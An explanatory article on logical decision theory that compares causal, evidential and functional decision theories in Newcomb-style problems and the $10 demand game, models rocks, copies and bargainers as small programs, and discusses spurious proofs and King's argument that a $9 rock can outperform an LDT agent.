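# Logical decision theory and knowledge of the opponent: fixed objects, strategic agents and what counts as winning

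## Decision theories, games and the two bargaining problems used here

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose. Game theory deals with choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of decision theories in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other agents' predictions of its choice.

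How an LDT agent should act therefore depends a good deal on what it knows about its opponent. Suppose two parties can share $10 only if their claims total no more than $10, and the agent's opponent is a stone that happens to be marked "$9". Taking the remaining $1 looks sensible. Now suppose the opponent is a bargainer who has committed to taking $9 or nothing because he expected people to give in. The agent faces the same demand, but the right answer may be different. Decision theorists disagree about when the two cases really differ, and about what counts as doing well in either.

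### Causal, evidential and logical decision theory

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the option, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Participants disagree about what "given the option" means.

A causal decision theory (CDT) agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed everything the act cannot causally influence. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe CDT as the modern academic standard in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, but argue against it. An evidential decision theory (EDT) agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. A logical decision theory (LDT) agent follows the rule "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your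 decision algorithm," as stated in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* on the reference wiki Arbital.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows where the theories part. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state it with the following numbers. A transparent box A holds $1,000. An opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has now gone. The agent may take box B alone or take both. (Dollars stand for utility throughout.)

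- On EDT, taking only box B would be evidence that the box is full. Its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. The EDT agent takes one box.
- On CDT, the contents of box B are already settled. If the agent thinks that the box is full with probability *p*, one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The CDT agent takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000.
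- On LDT, the predictor's forecast and the agent's act both depend on what the agent's procedure outputs. The agent compares a world in which the procedure outputs "one box", where the million is 99% likely to be there, with a world in which it outputs "two boxes", where the million is 99% likely to be missing. It takes one box.

EDT and LDT agree on the act and the arithmetic here, but Yudkowsky and Soares separate them with the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. (Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already knows how much it wants to smoke learns nothing further from the act.) CDT and LDT agents smoke. LDT treats the lesion differently from Newcomb's predictor because only the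 predictor works out what the agent will decide.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation in Newcomb's problem *subjunctive dependence*, which holds between two physical systems when both compute the same function. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's answer. If both calculators are pink, their colours are not linked in this way. When an LDT agent considers what would follow from its choice, it counts links like the one between the answers, but not coincidences like the matching colours. It must therefore reason about what would be true if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general account of such reasoning.

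### Policies and updatelessness

Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT), a member of the LDT family, in their 2017 paper. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is an older member. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every observation the agent might make.

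Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates this. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city in exchange for $1,000, which the agent would withdraw from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying. The agent values survival at the equivalent of $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a CDT agent refuses to pay because it would gain nothing by doing so. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows it is safe and paying would be evidence only that it is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

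A UDT agent compares policies from the standpoint of the desert. If the driver errs once in a hundred times in either direction, the policy "pay on reaching the city" has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while "refuse on reaching the city" has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. So the agent adopts the first policy and pays in the city, even though nobody can take back the lift by then. The agent is *updateless* in that it uses what it sees to find out which clause of its policy applies, but not to reconsider which policy was best.

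For simplicity, the 2017 paper presents a version of FDT that chooses among actions. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses among policies, and that the difference matters in some problems with several agents. Arbital defines FDT as the policy version and notes that this makes it updateless. The hitchhiker problem does not strictly require the policy version. An FDT agent that considers only what its procedure outputs on the input "I am in the city" already decides to pay, because the driver's forecast depends on that same output. The policy version matters more in bargaining, where a bargainer may see any of several offers and the other side may care how he would respond to each.

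Many people find the updateless answer odd. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker problem has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where most philosophers would take both boxes even though they can see the million. They attribute the difference in intuition to framing. A practical worry is that which policy looks best in advance depends on the agent's starting beliefs about whom it will meet, and those beliefs can be wrong.

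### Games, and games against nature

A *game* is a decision problem in which the result for each agent, or player, depends on the choices of the others. A player's *payoff* is the utility they get from a combination of choices. A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff possible given the others' choices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination in which everyone is playing a best response, so no player could gain by changing only their own choice. A *mixed strategy* is a random choice with set probabilities, such as going left 30% of the time.

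John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical form in 1944. Writers in that tradition treat a problem with only one decision-maker as a "game against nature". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The kicker need only consider the rock's mass, the slope and his own foot, but he must expect a person to anticipate the kick.

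The same article describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, the second carries a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20% risk from cobras. If he is alone, he takes the safe bridge. Now suppose a pursuer waits at one bridge and is certain to shoot him dead if he picks it. If she can predict which bridge he will take, he dies, so he has to choose at random. If she cares only about whether he dies, then in equilibrium he takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, and survives about 60% of the time. He uses the most dangerous bridge most often, even though the rocks and cobras are just as dangerous as before, because someone is now reasoning about what he will do.

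Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, considers "games against nature" an unfortunate phrase and instead separates decision theory from game theory by how the agent models the opponent. He treats other people as part of the outer world. A player assigns probabilities to their possible actions and maximises expected utility, as with the traffic or the weather, and in daily life people often do no more than this. Game theory begins when the player theorises about the others as decision-makers with their own aims and beliefs. On this account, the same person can be modelled in either way.

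In Spohn's model, the player's probabilities for the other side's moves stay the same whichever act she is considering, but an LDT agent lets them vary with its own policy when the other side has predicted that policy. Spohn seems to have moved toward the LDT view, since Yudkowsky and Soares list a 2012 work of his among the forerunners of FDT.

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect in its simplest form. Each of two players cooperates or defects, once, without communication. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the agent's first:

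| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields one more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and a CDT agent defects, even against an exact copy of itself. An LDT agent cooperates with its copy, since their outputs cannot differ and mutual cooperation yields 2 each while mutual defection yields 1. It also cooperates if the other player's procedure tracks its own closely enough that their moves match 90% of the time. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for defecting. The break-even point is a match rate of 75%. Against an opponent whose move is unrelated to the agent's procedure, the LDT agent defects, as the CDT agent does.

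Chicken is closer to bargaining. Two drivers head towards each other at speed, and each would like the other to give way. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has these payoffs:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 10%. Schwarz then supposes that the other driver is known to be insane and certain to go straight. An agent who maximises expected utility has to swerve, so the insane driver wins. This gives players a reason to seem insane. Schwarz repeats a rumour that during the Cold War the CIA leaked false stories of an alcoholic US president, while the KGB doctored medical reports to make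 Brezhnev look senile, each hoping to convince the other side that it would not back down.

### The ultimatum game and the demand game

Two small bargaining problems over $10 carry most of the argument about LDT and stubborn opponents.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player (the Proposer) offers the other (the Responder) a whole number of dollars from $1 to $9. If the Responder accepts, he gets the offer and the Proposer keeps the rest. If he refuses, both get nothing. They play once.

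Suppose the offer is $1. A CDT Responder accepts, because accepting causes him to have $1 and refusing causes him to have nothing. An EDT Responder also accepts. He has already seen the offer, so refusing can no longer be evidence that the Proposer would offer more, only that he has lost a dollar. A Proposer who knows she faces either of them offers $1 and keeps $9. An LDT Responder also considers that the Proposer may have worked out how he would answer each offer before she chose one, in which case his policy helped to set the offer.

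In ordinary game theory, a Responder's policy of refusing anything under $5 can be part of a Nash equilibrium. The Proposer's best response is to offer $5, and against that offer the Responder can't do better with any other policy. Many game theorists discard this equilibrium because a Responder who was actually offered $1 would lose money by refusing it. They keep only equilibria in which every player's plan would still be a best response at each point where he might have to act. An updateless agent judges the policy as a whole and in advance, so it has no such reason to discard the equilibrium.

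In the *demand game*, each player names a whole number of dollars without seeing the other's number. If the two demands sum to at most $10, each player gets what he named, and otherwise both get nothing. Economists call the version with a single divisible dollar Divide-the-Dollar. In *Divide-the-Dollar game revisited*, Anbarci (2001) calls it a major setback of the game that every division of the dollar is a Nash equilibrium outcome.

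Suppose one player demands *x* dollars and the other demands 10 − *x*, with both amounts above zero. If the first player asks for less, he gets less, and if he asks for more, the total passes $10 and he gets nothing. The same holds for the second player. So neither can gain by changing only his own demand, whether the split is $9 and $1 or $5 and $5. In whole dollars there are nine such pairs.

Some equilibria are bad for both players. If both demand $10, both get nothing, and neither can do better by changing only his own demand. In another equilibrium, which uses mixed strategies, each player demands $9 with probability 8/9 and $1 with probability 1/9. Each then has an expected payoff of $1, and with probability 64/81 both demand $9 and get nothing.

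The payoffs therefore do not single out a split. Anything that does must come from elsewhere, such as a shared idea of a fair share or what each player knows about the other. An agent who is sure that the other side will demand $9 has one best response, which is to demand $1. A best response takes the other side's demand as given, which is appropriate for the stone because its demand is fixed. But if the other side is a bargainer who would have demanded less had he expected a refusal, an LDT agent must also consider how its readiness to accept $1 affected his demand.

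## How a logical decision theory represents the game and the opponent

An LDT agent in the demand game needs to know the rules, the payoff for each pair of demands, which demands the opponent might make, and how likely each one is. It also needs to know what the opponent's action depends on, and above all whether it depends on the agent's own policy.

The agent faces the same $9 demand from the stone and from the committed bargainer, and the two cases differ only in what the demand depends on. A *rock* is an opponent whose move does not depend on anything that happens during play. It is a *natural rock* if nobody chose its move to influence the agent, and a *designed rock* if someone made it hoping to profit from the agent's reaction. An opponent is *responsive* if his move, or his maker's choice, would have been different if the agent's policy had been different.

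Many models of decision-making cannot represent this kind of dependence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call a model *dualistic* if the environment has no information about the agent except its actions. Such a model is accurate enough for a program playing chess. In a *physicalistic* model, the agent is part of its environment, which may contain information about the agent that the agent lacks. One of their everyday examples is an employer judging whether a worker can be trusted. If the stakes are high enough, such a judgment need only be slightly better than chance to create a problem like Newcomb's.

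FDT takes the agent's knowledge of the game and the opponent as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories only in cases where the agent's model of its situation is accurate because, they argue, an agent that mistakes chess for checkers reveals little about how well it makes decisions. So when an LDT agent gives up $9 to someone who would have settled for $5, the fault may lie in its model of that person rather than in the theory.

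### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT with one equation, which in plain notation is:

```
FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises  E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )
```

Here *x* is what the agent has observed, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value.

- P is a probability distribution over everything in the agent's model. Besides physical facts, such as the other side's demand, it covers the outputs of mathematical functions. It might include a variable for 6288 + 1048, with nearly all the probability on 7336.
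- G is a graph with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables depend on which. A CDT agent uses a graph of causes. An FDT agent's graph also has arrows for logical dependence.
- The FDT(P, G, x) on the right is the name of one node in the graph, the one for the output of the agent's own decision function on its present inputs. The agent can have a variable for this output before it knows the value. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.
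- The *do* operator is an intervention on a node. Everitt and his co-authors give the standard definition. A graph lets one write the probability of a whole situation as a product, with one factor for each variable given the variables that point to it. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its factor and puts the chosen value wherever that variable appears in the others. Everything downstream of the node then changes, and everything else keeps its old probability.

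CDT has almost the same equation, but a CDT agent intervenes on the node for its physical act.

In the demand game, an arrow runs from each demand to the payoff node. Against a natural rock, the agent's decision node points only to its own demand. The rock's demand stays at $9 whatever value the agent considers for that node, so demanding $1 earns $1 and any other demand earns nothing. Against an exact copy, the decision node points to both demands. Setting it to $5 makes both sides demand $5, while setting it to $9 makes both demand $9 and get nothing.

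The best demand also depends on the probabilities. If the copy malfunctions one time in ten and demands $9 instead, setting the node to $5 has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $5 = $4.50. Setting it to $1 earns $1 for certain, since $1 is compatible with either demand. The agent should still demand $5, and would switch to $1 only if the copy malfunctioned more than 80% of the time.

FDT also differs from CDT in how it uses observations. When a CDT agent sees something new, it revises its probabilities. An FDT agent intervenes on a different node, which represents its function's output given the new observation. If an FDT agent sees a stone marked "$9", it considers what would follow from each possible output of its function on the input "a stone marked $9". If someone worked out that output before deciding whether to put the stone there, the graph has an arrow from the output to whether the stone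 is there.

The version on Arbital ranges over policies:

```
Q(s) = [ the policy π that maximises  Σ U(o) · P( Q = π ▷ o ) ] (s)
```

Q is the whole calculation that the agent is running, *s* is what it senses, and U(o) is the utility of outcome *o*. The triangle marks the probability of *o* if we suppose, as a matter of logic, that Q outputs the policy π. The agent finds the best policy and looks up what it prescribes for *s*. Arbital describes two ways to calculate this probability, one with graphs like those above and one with formal proofs, and presents both as incomplete.

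### Searching for proofs about a world program

In the proof-based approach, a computer program takes the place of the graph. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* presented an early version, in which a function `world()` calls a function `agent()` and returns a utility. Slepnev (2011) developed the idea with Vladimir Nesov in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The universe is a program U that returns the agent's payoff. The agent is a subprogram A inside U, and it has the source code of both.

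Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. U calls A once to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and again to carry out the agent's choice. The code of U alone is enough to prove that if A() = "one box" then U() = 1,000,000, and that if A() = "two boxes" then U() = 1,000. Nobody has to tell the agent that one of the calls is a prediction, or where its copies are. If U contains a disguised copy of A, the agent can still take the copy into account as long as it can prove that the copy is equivalent to A.

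Soares and Fallenstein give a version that starts from the best outcome. The agent works in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and proceeds as follows:

1. List the possible payoffs from highest to lowest, and list the available actions.
2. Take the highest payoff *u*. For each action *a* in turn, check whether PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u".
3. At the first such proof, stop and output *a*.
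4. If there is none, move to the next payoff down and repeat.
5. If the payoffs run out, output the first action on the list.

When the agent might make different observations, it searches over policies instead of actions. No real computer could run this procedure, because it requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not propose a practical algorithm.

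### Four opponents in the demand game

In the programs below, `pay(ours, theirs)` returns the agent's payoff in the demand game, and demands run from 0 to 10.

```
def U():                                # a natural rock
    return pay(A(), 9)
```

The agent looks for a demand that provably earns $10, then $9, and so on. No demand earns more than $1 against a fixed demand of $9, so the agent searches down to $1, finds that demanding $1 earns $1, and stops. The only call to A is the one for the agent's own demand.

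```
def U():                                # an exact copy of the agent
    return pay(A(), A())
```

Now A supplies both demands. Any demand from $6 to $10 earns nothing, because the copy demands the same amount. At a payoff of 5, the agent finds a proof that demanding $5 earns that payoff, so it demands $5. A CDT agent would treat the second call to A as an already fixed number. It would demand $5 if it expected the other side to demand $5, but nothing in the program makes it expect that.

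```
def U():                                # a bargainer who reads the agent's policy
    return pay(A(), best_reply(A()))
```

Here `best_reply` is the demand that pays the bargainer most, given the agent's demand, with ties going to the largest. If the agent demands $5, the bargainer demands $5. If it demands $9, he demands $1. If it demands $10, he gets nothing whatever he does, so he demands $10 and the agent gets nothing either. The agent therefore demands $9 and gets it, and nothing in FDT or in the proof search makes it stop at a fair share. The bargainer now gives way to a demand he takes as fixed, as the agent did with the natural rock.

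```
def U():                                # a designer who may leave a rock
    if A("rock") == 1:
        return pay(A("rock"), 9)
    else:
        return pay(A("person"), 5)
```

The designer works out how the agent would respond to a rock marked 9. If the agent would demand $1, he leaves the rock and collects $9. Otherwise he turns up in person and demands $5. The agent might see either a rock or a person, so it has to compare policies. Any policy of demanding $1 when it sees the rock earns $1, while a policy of demanding some other amount when it sees the rock and $5 when it sees the person earns $5. The agent picks a policy that earns $5, so the designer leaves no rock.

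The table gives the agent's payoff for three demands. The demand in the last row is the agent's response to the rock. The agent would demand $5 if it faced the designer in person.

| Opponent | What A affects besides the agent's own demand | $1 | $5 | $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rock | Nothing | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Exact copy | The copy's demand | $1 | $5 | $0 |
| Bargainer who reads the policy | His demand | $1 | $5 | $9 |
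| Designer who may leave a rock | Whether there is a rock | $1 | $5 | $5 |

A natural rock and a designed one would look the same to an agent in front of them. The programs that represent them differ because A("rock") helps determine whether the designer leaves his rock.

Critics find LDT hardest to accept here. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, discusses a person who is already being blackmailed and could escape ruin by paying $1. The referee thinks the victim should obviously pay, since it is too late to avoid being blackmailed. The referee also points out that in such cases FDT evaluates an act only by scenarios in which the agent never performs it. That is true of the designer program, where the policy of refusing the rock earns $5 in a run with no rock to refuse. An LDT agent would answer that the designer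 consulted this policy before acting. But if the designer misjudged the policy and left a rock anyway, the agent that refuses it misses out on $1.

Even if the agent knows that somebody made the rock, whether it should accept $1 also depends on what the designer would do if the rock were going to fail. One line of the designer program specifies this. If he would have stayed at home, that line would return 0, the agent would be choosing between $1 and nothing, and it would do best to accept $1. This leaves open how much the agent should concede when the designer reads policies badly or not at all.

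A modeller can also easily write the wrong program. If an opponent demands $9 because he has heard that LDT agents give way, someone might model him as a plain 9, as though he were a natural rock. The agent's proofs would all be valid, but about a program that leaves out the reason for his demand.

### Supposing that a function has a different output

The four programs are easy cases because anyone can see where A occurs in them, but a real opponent does not come with such a program. For CDT, Judea Pearl worked out how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent who runs it in another programming language. Recognising exact copies would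 not be enough, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or might act on a rough impression of how the agent thinks.

Yudkowsky and Soares's equation needs a ready-made graph because there is no general account of *logical counterfactuals*, statements about what would be true if a function had an output that it does not have. An agent whose function outputs 1 has to suppose something impossible in order to consider demanding $5. Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally have an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates P as though that sentence were true, but they do not know how to define one.

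The referee doubts that any good model of such suppositions exists. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT in fact recommends one box in Newcomb's problem, then supposing that it recommends two would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million dollars. He also argues that the revised probabilities would be incoherent, because the agent would presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. It is also unclear what else should change, such as whether FDT's outputs in other problems would stay the same if its output in one problem were different.

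He suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", which is possible because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They argue that this brings back the same difficulty, because to get Newcomb's problem right, the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicted its actual function had predicted the other one.

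Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) call the difficulty of reasoning about logically impossible suppositions technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow class of suppositions, such as how a particular predictor would have responded to a different output. This reply works best for an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do, since mathematicians likewise don't know whether the conjecture is true. It helps less once the agent is sure of its output and still has to evaluate the alternatives.

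Another option is for the agent to treat its output as evidence. It would ask how probable each outcome is given that its decision function has a certain output, instead of intervening on the function. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues for this because real agents are rarely exact copies, and two agents may approximate the same theory with slightly different algorithms. An agent that intervenes only on its own algorithm leaves the other's output unchanged and so defects, while one that treats its output as evidence about the other's can cooperate. The same issue would arise in the demand game against an opponent who is almost a copy. But conditioning on an output can fail, as Soares and Fallenstein note, because if an agent is certain it will not do something, the probabilities given that it does are not well defined.

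*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is more hopeful. It proposes lines of research that its author thinks have a high chance of basically solving the problem, though he presents them as work in progress. Logicians are still working on conditionals with impossible antecedents, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

### Spurious proofs

The proof-based approach replaces "if A were to output *a*, the payoff would be *u*" with the logical implication "A() = a implies U() = u". An implication is true whenever its first part is false. If A does not demand $5, then "A() = 5 implies U() = 1,000" is true, and so is the same statement with any other payoff. A proof of such a statement is *spurious* if it relies only on showing that A will not take the action.

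Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can go wrong in a very simple world that pays 5 for one action and 10 for another. His agent looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the higher one. It ought to take the 10, but it may reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5.
2. Then PA also proves that it does not take the 10, and therefore that taking the 10 implies a payoff of 0.
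3. If the agent finds this spurious proof before the genuine one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
4. So if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, the agent does take the 5.

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, then PA proves S. So PA proves that the agent takes the 5, and the agent takes it. The argument works only if the agent knows enough about the order of its own search to be sure it will find the spurious proof first.

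Nesov's remedy is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its axioms prove that it will not take some action. If they do, it takes that action immediately. If the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists. The agent may still prove some implications that are true only because their first part is false, but *Controlling Constant Programs* explains that these do no harm as long as the agent cannot tell which ones they are.

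Starting from the highest payoff has a similar effect. Suppose, against the natural rock, that PA could prove that the agent does not demand $5. PA would then also prove that demanding $5 earns $10. The agent would find this proof, or another like it, in the first round of its search and act on it. It would then have to earn $10, which is impossible against a rock that takes $9. So PA cannot prove that the agent will not demand $5. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for a class of simple agents that know their search order, trying the best possible payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result. He finds this unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code.

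The protection covers an agent reasoning about itself, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that the same procedure can fail when it evaluates another program. Their example is a program that always outputs "Low", in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. PA can easily prove that the program never outputs Medium, so it also proves that outputting Medium would earn 3. The search may then name Medium as the program's best policy. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program would get if it chose High, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

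An opponent might also exploit an agent's trust in proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and then acts on it. A malicious supplier can give the agent a proof that is valid but spurious.

PA can prove the wrong payoff for an action even when nobody is cheating. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so earns 10. Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so action 1 appears to be worth 10. But PA proves that taking action 1 implies a payoff of 0. To see why, suppose that this implication is provable and that the agent takes action 1. Then PA must also prove that action 1 earns 10,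 and the two results together imply that the agent does not take action 1. But PA can also prove that the agent does take it, so PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that the implication is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the implication. The agent takes action 2 and earns 5. The post concludes that action 1 would not have earned 0, even though PA proves the implication.

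### Two LDT agents facing each other

None of the four opponents is another LDT agent with its own code and interests. If the opponent B were one, the program would be `pay(A(), B())`, and B would also search for proofs about A. To work out what follows from demanding $9, A would have to know how B would respond, which depends on what B can prove about A. Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak for the necessary proofs in such cases. If A finds no proof for any payoff, it takes the first action in its list, whose order is arbitrary.

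When Slepnev published his model in 2011, commenters considered the case of two agents with the same algorithm and the same payoffs trivial. They considered the case of different algorithms moderately difficult, and the candidate solutions worked only by favouring one outcome in advance. One commenter wrote that for different payoffs "we have no foothold at all". Researchers have since made some progress with *modal agents*, simplified programs that act on what they can prove about each other, but mainly in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is an obvious goal.

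The demand game has no such target. If each agent models the other as the bargainer who reads its policy and gives the best reply, both demand $9 and get nothing. If each models the other as a natural rock marked 9, both demand $1 and leave $8 unclaimed. In both cases, each agent chooses correctly for the program it assumed, but that program doesn't describe the other agent.

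## The argument that a rock demanding $9 does better

Nobody has shown in general what two LDT agents would demand from each other, but together they can never get more than $10. Christopher King builds on this limit in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*. He argues that a stone with "$9" painted on it does better than an LDT agent at one particular problem, which is to play the demand game against an LDT agent. He then gives a short proof that every possible agent has some problem at which another agent does better. (King calls the demand game the symmetrical ultimatum game, and in his version each player has to ask for at least $1.)

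King defines rationality as winning, so that one agent is more rational than another in a given problem if it gets a higher expected payoff there. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's January 2008 essay on Newcomb's problem. A later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, summarises the essay's message as "Rationalists should win", meaning that people whose way of thinking keeps giving them bad results should change it.

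### Playing against an LDT agent

King first considers a CDT agent as the player, and states that the LDT agent demands $9 and the CDT agent ends up with $1. Yudkowsky (2016) describes the same outcome in *Ultimatum Game*, where a CDT Proposer simulates an LDT Responder, sees that it will reject anything less than $9, and offers $9 to keep the remaining $1.

The demand game has the same result if the CDT agent can foresee the LDT agent's demand, because the CDT agent then acts like the bargainer who reads the agent's policy and gives his best reply. If it can't foresee the demand, it has no particular reason to ask for only $1. But the case against LDT does not depend on this.

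Now put an LDT agent in the player's seat, so that it faces another agent like itself. King calls LDT underspecified, but he needs only an upper limit on what the agent can earn:

1. In any single play, the two payoffs add up to at most $10.
2. Both players use the same procedure in the same position, so they have the same expected payoff. Call it *v*.
3. Therefore 2*v* ≤ $10, and *v* is at most $5.

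In the comments on his post, King stresses that this holds however well the agents predict each other and whatever they suppose about each other's choices. If they use a coin toss they both see to decide who demands $9 and who demands $1, each still averages $5. If they instead agree that whoever comes first in the alphabet demands $9, the average over the two seats is still $5, but the agent in the worse seat gets only $1.

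LDT agents may average less than this limit. If the two agents choose independently, they can average $5 each only if both always demand $5, because any variation would sometimes make their demands total more or less than $10. In the mixed equilibrium where each demands $9 with probability 8/9, they average only $1.

In the final case, a natural $9 rock is in the seat. The LDT agent opposite demands $1, so the rock gets $9, at least $4 more than an LDT agent would get in the same seat.

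The table gives the row player's expected payoff against each opponent, assuming that the LDT agent knows which opponent it faces and regards both rocks as natural.

| Player | Against an LDT agent | Against a $9 rock | Against a $1 rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDT agent | At most $5 | $1 | $9 |
| $9 rock | $9 | $0 | $9 |
| $1 rock | $1 | $1 | $1 |

Each column is a separate problem, so the relevant comparison is between results in the same column. The LDT agent gets or ties for the best available result against either rock, and falls short only against another LDT agent. A commenter on King's post points out that if the problem were "play against your own copy", $9 rocks would get $0 and LDT agents would probably get $5.

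A $9 rock's average winnings therefore depend on its opponents. Suppose a fraction *p* of opponents are $9 rocks, the rest are LDT agents, and LDT agents get $5 each when they play each other. An LDT agent then averages 5 − 4*p* dollars and a $9 rock averages 9 − 9*p*. The rock does better until rocks make up 80% of the opponents, at which point both average $1.80. This calculation assumes that LDT agents keep treating the rocks as natural however many there are. If people were putting rocks there because rocks do well, the LDT agents would have reason to stop giving in.

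### The proof for any agent

The proof covers any agent X, and divides into two cases according to what X demands when it faces a natural $9 rock.

- **X always demands $1.** Consider the problem of playing against X. By symmetry, X averages at most $5 in this problem, while a $9 rock gets $9.
- **X sometimes demands more than $1.** It gets nothing on those occasions, so it averages less than $1. Consider the problem of playing against a $9 rock. An agent that always demands $1, such as a $1 rock, gets $1 in this problem.

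This reasoning applies however X reaches its decisions, so X could be a CDT agent, a person, or a printed list of answers. King remarks that, as a special case, humans can never be rational.

The rocks fail the same test. A $1 rock falls under the first case because it demands $1 from a $9 rock. Against another $1 rock it gets $1, where a $9 rock would get $9. A $9 rock falls under the second case because it gets nothing against another $9 rock, where a $1 rock would get $1. For each agent, the proof gives a problem on which some other agent does better, but that other agent is not always the same one, and it does badly on a different problem.

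King still has an intuition that LDT is the best decision theory so far, and he doesn't recommend replacing it with a rock. But he denies that any theorem could show that LDT is always rational, and he also denies that some other agent could fix the problem. He suggests that rationality may need a new definition, and mentions dropping the winning standard and defining rationality as LDT. Some commenters see the proof as a "no free lunch" theorem, which would make it more a limit on what any agent can do than a complaint about LDT.

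The proof works for any rock that demands more than half, not just the $9 rock. If a rock demands $6 and X always demands $4 from it, the rock gets $6 against X, whereas X gets at most $5 against its own copy. If X sometimes demands anything other than $4, it averages less than $4 against the $6 rock, where a $4 rock would do better. The proof fails for a $5 rock, because X can get $5 from both the rock and its own copy.

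In the first case, X earns at least $4 less than the $9 rock, while in the second, an X that refuses the dollar one time in a hundred loses an average of one cent. The difference matters because a commenter objected that an LDT agent could refuse often enough that an unfair demand doesn't pay. King replied that he had assumed LDT would fall under the first case, and that if it doesn't, the second case shows it to be irrational. He is right by his definition, since any shortfall counts, but someone choosing between agents would also want to know how much each one loses.

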